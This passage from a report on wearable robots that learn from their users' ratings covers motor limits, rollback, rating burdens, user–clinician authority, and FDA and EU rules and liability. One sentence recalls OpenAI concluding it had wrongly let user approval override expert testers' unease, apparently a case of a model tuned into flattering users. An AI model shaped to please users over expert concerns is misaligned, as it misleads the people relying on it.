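Xia and colleagues warn that a wearable robot that learns by trial and error might apply harmful torque to its wearer. Even a small risk per step adds up over a day. If the controller tries one random variation per step, and one variation in 10,000 is bad enough to cause a stumble, someone who walks 5,000 steps a day has a 39% chance of at least one such stumble on any given day.

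A bad rating after a fall comes too late to prevent it, and high ratings can outweigh a penalty in the reward, as in the example of the three settings. Safeguards outside the reward are more reliable because no rating can outweigh them.

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on the commands that reach the motors or muscles. Pilarski and colleagues' simulated arm capped speed at 1023. At the start of training, about 32% of the learner's random speeds would have exceeded that limit. In the published algorithm, the update used the speed the learner had drawn, not the capped speed the arm received. Approval of a movement at 1023 could therefore teach the learner to request 1500. The cap still protects the user, but the learner may keep requesting speeds above it.

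Jagodnik and colleagues built the limit into the policy. Their controller adds its random variation to a number x and then converts the result into a stimulation level:

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An x of 0 gives half strength and an x of 4 gives 98%, but no value gives more than 100%. On a real arm, a clinician would still have to set the 100% level for each muscle below the point that causes pain or injury.

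Even a modest push can trip someone if it comes at the wrong moment, so a cap on strength is not enough. A second limit can restrict how fast the torque changes. If the controller acts 100 times a second and the torque can change by at most 60 newton-metres per second, one bad action can shift it by at most 0.6 newton-metres. A third limit can block backward pushes while the leg is swinging forward. Designers also have to decide what happens when a limit is reached or a sensor fails. Cutting the power may be safe for a hand but dangerous for a knee that is carrying its user's weight, so the knee needs a tested fallback, such as stiffening.

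Designers can limit the wearer to a menu of settings that engineers have already checked, such as the library of stable gaits for the Atalante exoskeleton. Careless or dishonest ratings can then at worst select the least suitable setting on the menu. Checking takes time because settings that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Five values for each of four timings make 625 combinations, which would take more than ten hours of walking at one minute each. Designers might therefore test the extremes on people and the rest in simulation. The menu may still not include the best setting for a particular wearer.

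A device that updates only overnight tries no random variations while someone is wearing it. Before a new version takes over, software checks that it stays within the limits and performs at least as well as the old one on recorded movements. The wearer then tries it somewhere safe, perhaps holding a rail. This removes most of the danger of trial and error, but the device adapts more slowly and can learn only from variations that someone has scheduled.

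**Return to a known setting.** The device should store the last version that worked well and let the user restore it. It has to restore the critic and any reward model along with the policy, because otherwise the next round of learning may lead back to the version the user rejected. It should also wait to change versions until a safe moment, such as when the hand is empty or the user is standing still. Someone whose arms are paralysed would need to request the change by voice or with a head switch.

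A clinician can review any change that goes beyond the menu, ideally using measurements taken before and after it. Requiring approval for every small adjustment would make users wait for appointments again, so it makes more sense for the clinician to approve a range and let the user choose within it.

### People who find rating difficult

All of this assumes that people are willing and able to judge the device. Xia and colleagues say the main drawback of adjusting a device to its wearer's responses is long tuning, which tires people and makes them more likely to drop out. Jagodnik and colleagues write that nobody could live a normal life while constantly watching and rating their own arm. Dropouts can also make a method look better than it is if the results include only people with the stamina to finish.

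Giving ratings is harder for some users than for others. A stroke can take away the ability to speak or understand a question, and paralysis can make it slow to press a key. Someone in pain or with a memory problem may struggle to compare two settings. These people may have the most to gain from a device that suits them, but they will give the fewest and least reliable ratings.

Pooling ratings across users can widen the gap. Suppose 90 people give 100 ratings each, while 10 people who find rating difficult give 10 each. The second group is 10% of the users but gives only 1.1% of the ratings, so the shared controller will mostly reflect what the others like. Giving each person equal weight corrects the imbalance, but an average of 10 ratings is still about three times as uncertain as an average of 100.

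Better default settings would help users who give few ratings, particularly if the settings came from people with similar impairments. Asking fewer, more informative questions would also help. A device can also accept whatever response is easiest for its user, such as a blink or a correction. A carer could rate on the user's behalf, but can't feel the device and may value other things, such as finishing a meal quickly. Researchers should also report results separately for people who gave few ratings, because an average would hide how badly the device served them.

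### When user and clinician disagree

A prosthetist may want a stiffer ankle than the wearer does, or a therapist may want a brace to help less than the wearer wants. A fair way to settle such disagreements is to ask who can best judge the matter in dispute. Wearers can feel comfort and trust in their balance, and in the ankle study their judgements were far more consistent than the prosthetists'. Clinicians are better able to recognise damage that the wearer can't feel.

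This suggests three levels of authority. The manufacturer sets limits that prevent immediate injury, and neither the user nor the clinician can change them. The clinician may narrow these limits for a stated medical reason, such as a measured overload of the other knee. The user chooses the settings within whatever limits remain. A prosthetist who just thinks a stiffer ankle looks better would have no grounds to overrule the wearer.

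The decision is hard when a user understands the risk and still wants to go beyond the clinician's range. The two could agree on a trial, such as two weeks at the new setting, and decide beforehand what measurement would end it. If they still disagree, the user has a strong claim when the risk is only to their own long-term health, since adults accept such risks in sport and at work. But clinicians don't have to approve something they consider dangerous, and the user can ask for a second opinion. Refusing help is different from demanding more of it, and a competent adult should always be able to switch the device off or choose a gentler setting, provided the device can make the change without causing a fall.

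OpenAI concluded that it had been wrong to let users' approval outweigh its expert testers' unease. A clinic would make the equivalent mistake if it ignored a prosthetist's unease because the wearer's ratings were good. The right response is to investigate, for example by measuring the load on the other leg, and then discuss the result with the wearer.

With some devices, a professional enters the final settings. In a hypothetical example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), ventilator software recommends settings and a healthcare provider enters them. This works for a ventilator because its settings change only occasionally, but with a prosthetic hand that adjusts its grip all day, the clinician can only approve the rules in advance.

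### Rules for devices that change after sale

Regulators face a similar difficulty because they usually authorise a device in a fixed form. In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

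The plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). For a hip exoskeleton that learns from its wearer, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The software may move each push by up to 5% of a stride, at most once a week, separately for each wearer |
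| Modification protocol | Each new version must pass a walking test with no more stumbles than the old one, or the device keeps the old version |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, such as falls or overloaded joints, and how the limits and tests reduce the risks |

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between patients. FDA says it may help if manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. It also asks how they will monitor the device, whether users can opt out of an update and whether there is a plan to restore an earlier version. Most of the safeguards described above could therefore be included in a manufacturer's plan for such changes. FDA particularly encourages early discussions about implanted devices, which would include many muscle stimulators.

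An open-ended objective fits less well in a change plan, because FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to "learn whatever the user rates highly" does not meet that description, unlike a plan to shift a push by 5%. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer needs a new submission when it tests an update against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. By the same logic, an exoskeleton company that had promised to test updates by counting stumbles could not switch to counting good ratings without a new submission. If the wearer only chooses among settings that FDA has already authorised, the device probably hasn't changed in the relevant sense, so a bounded menu may not need a plan.

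This was still the approach in December 2026. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It also sets out when a change still needs a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance is not legally binding. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the 2024 version, stresses that the plans are optional.

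In August 2026, FDA also asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no requirements. It has little bearing on an ordinary actor-critic controller, but it could matter for products like Ma and colleagues' elbow exoskeleton, in which language models rewrite the control program.

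EU medical device law already applies to these products, and manufacturers generally need new approval for significant changes to devices that an outside body has certified. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need such certification. Like the FDA plans, the Act allows systems to keep learning after sale, because changes that the manufacturer specified at the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

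The added duties are not yet in force. On 29 June 2026, the EU adopted amendments that delay these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the political deal behind the amendments also provides for reducing AI Act requirements where medical device law already covers similar ground.

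The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that AI features which only assist users or optimise performance are no longer automatically high-risk, provided their failure doesn't endanger health or safety. A manufacturer might argue that software for fine-tuning comfort qualifies, but that would be hard to defend for a prosthetic knee, where a badly timed adjustment can cause a fall.

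### Who is liable for learned behaviour

If a controller learns a risky gait from its wearer's ratings and the wearer falls, the manufacturer might blame the wearer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it harder to avoid liability this way. It treats software as a product and doesn't require the injured person to prove negligence. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but pressing an approval key a few times seems a weak basis for that when the manufacturer asked for the ratings and could have limited their effect.

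In the US, a manufacturer's liability depends partly on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of approval protects manufacturers from many claims under state law. Manufacturers generally lack this protection for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an existing product. It is unclear how courts would treat behaviour that a device learned later under an authorised change plan.

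A clinician who approved an unsafe range could also face a claim. To find out what went wrong, investigators would need to know which version of the controller was running, what limits applied, who set them, and which ratings led to the change. A device that learns should therefore record this information, and its user should be able to get a copy.
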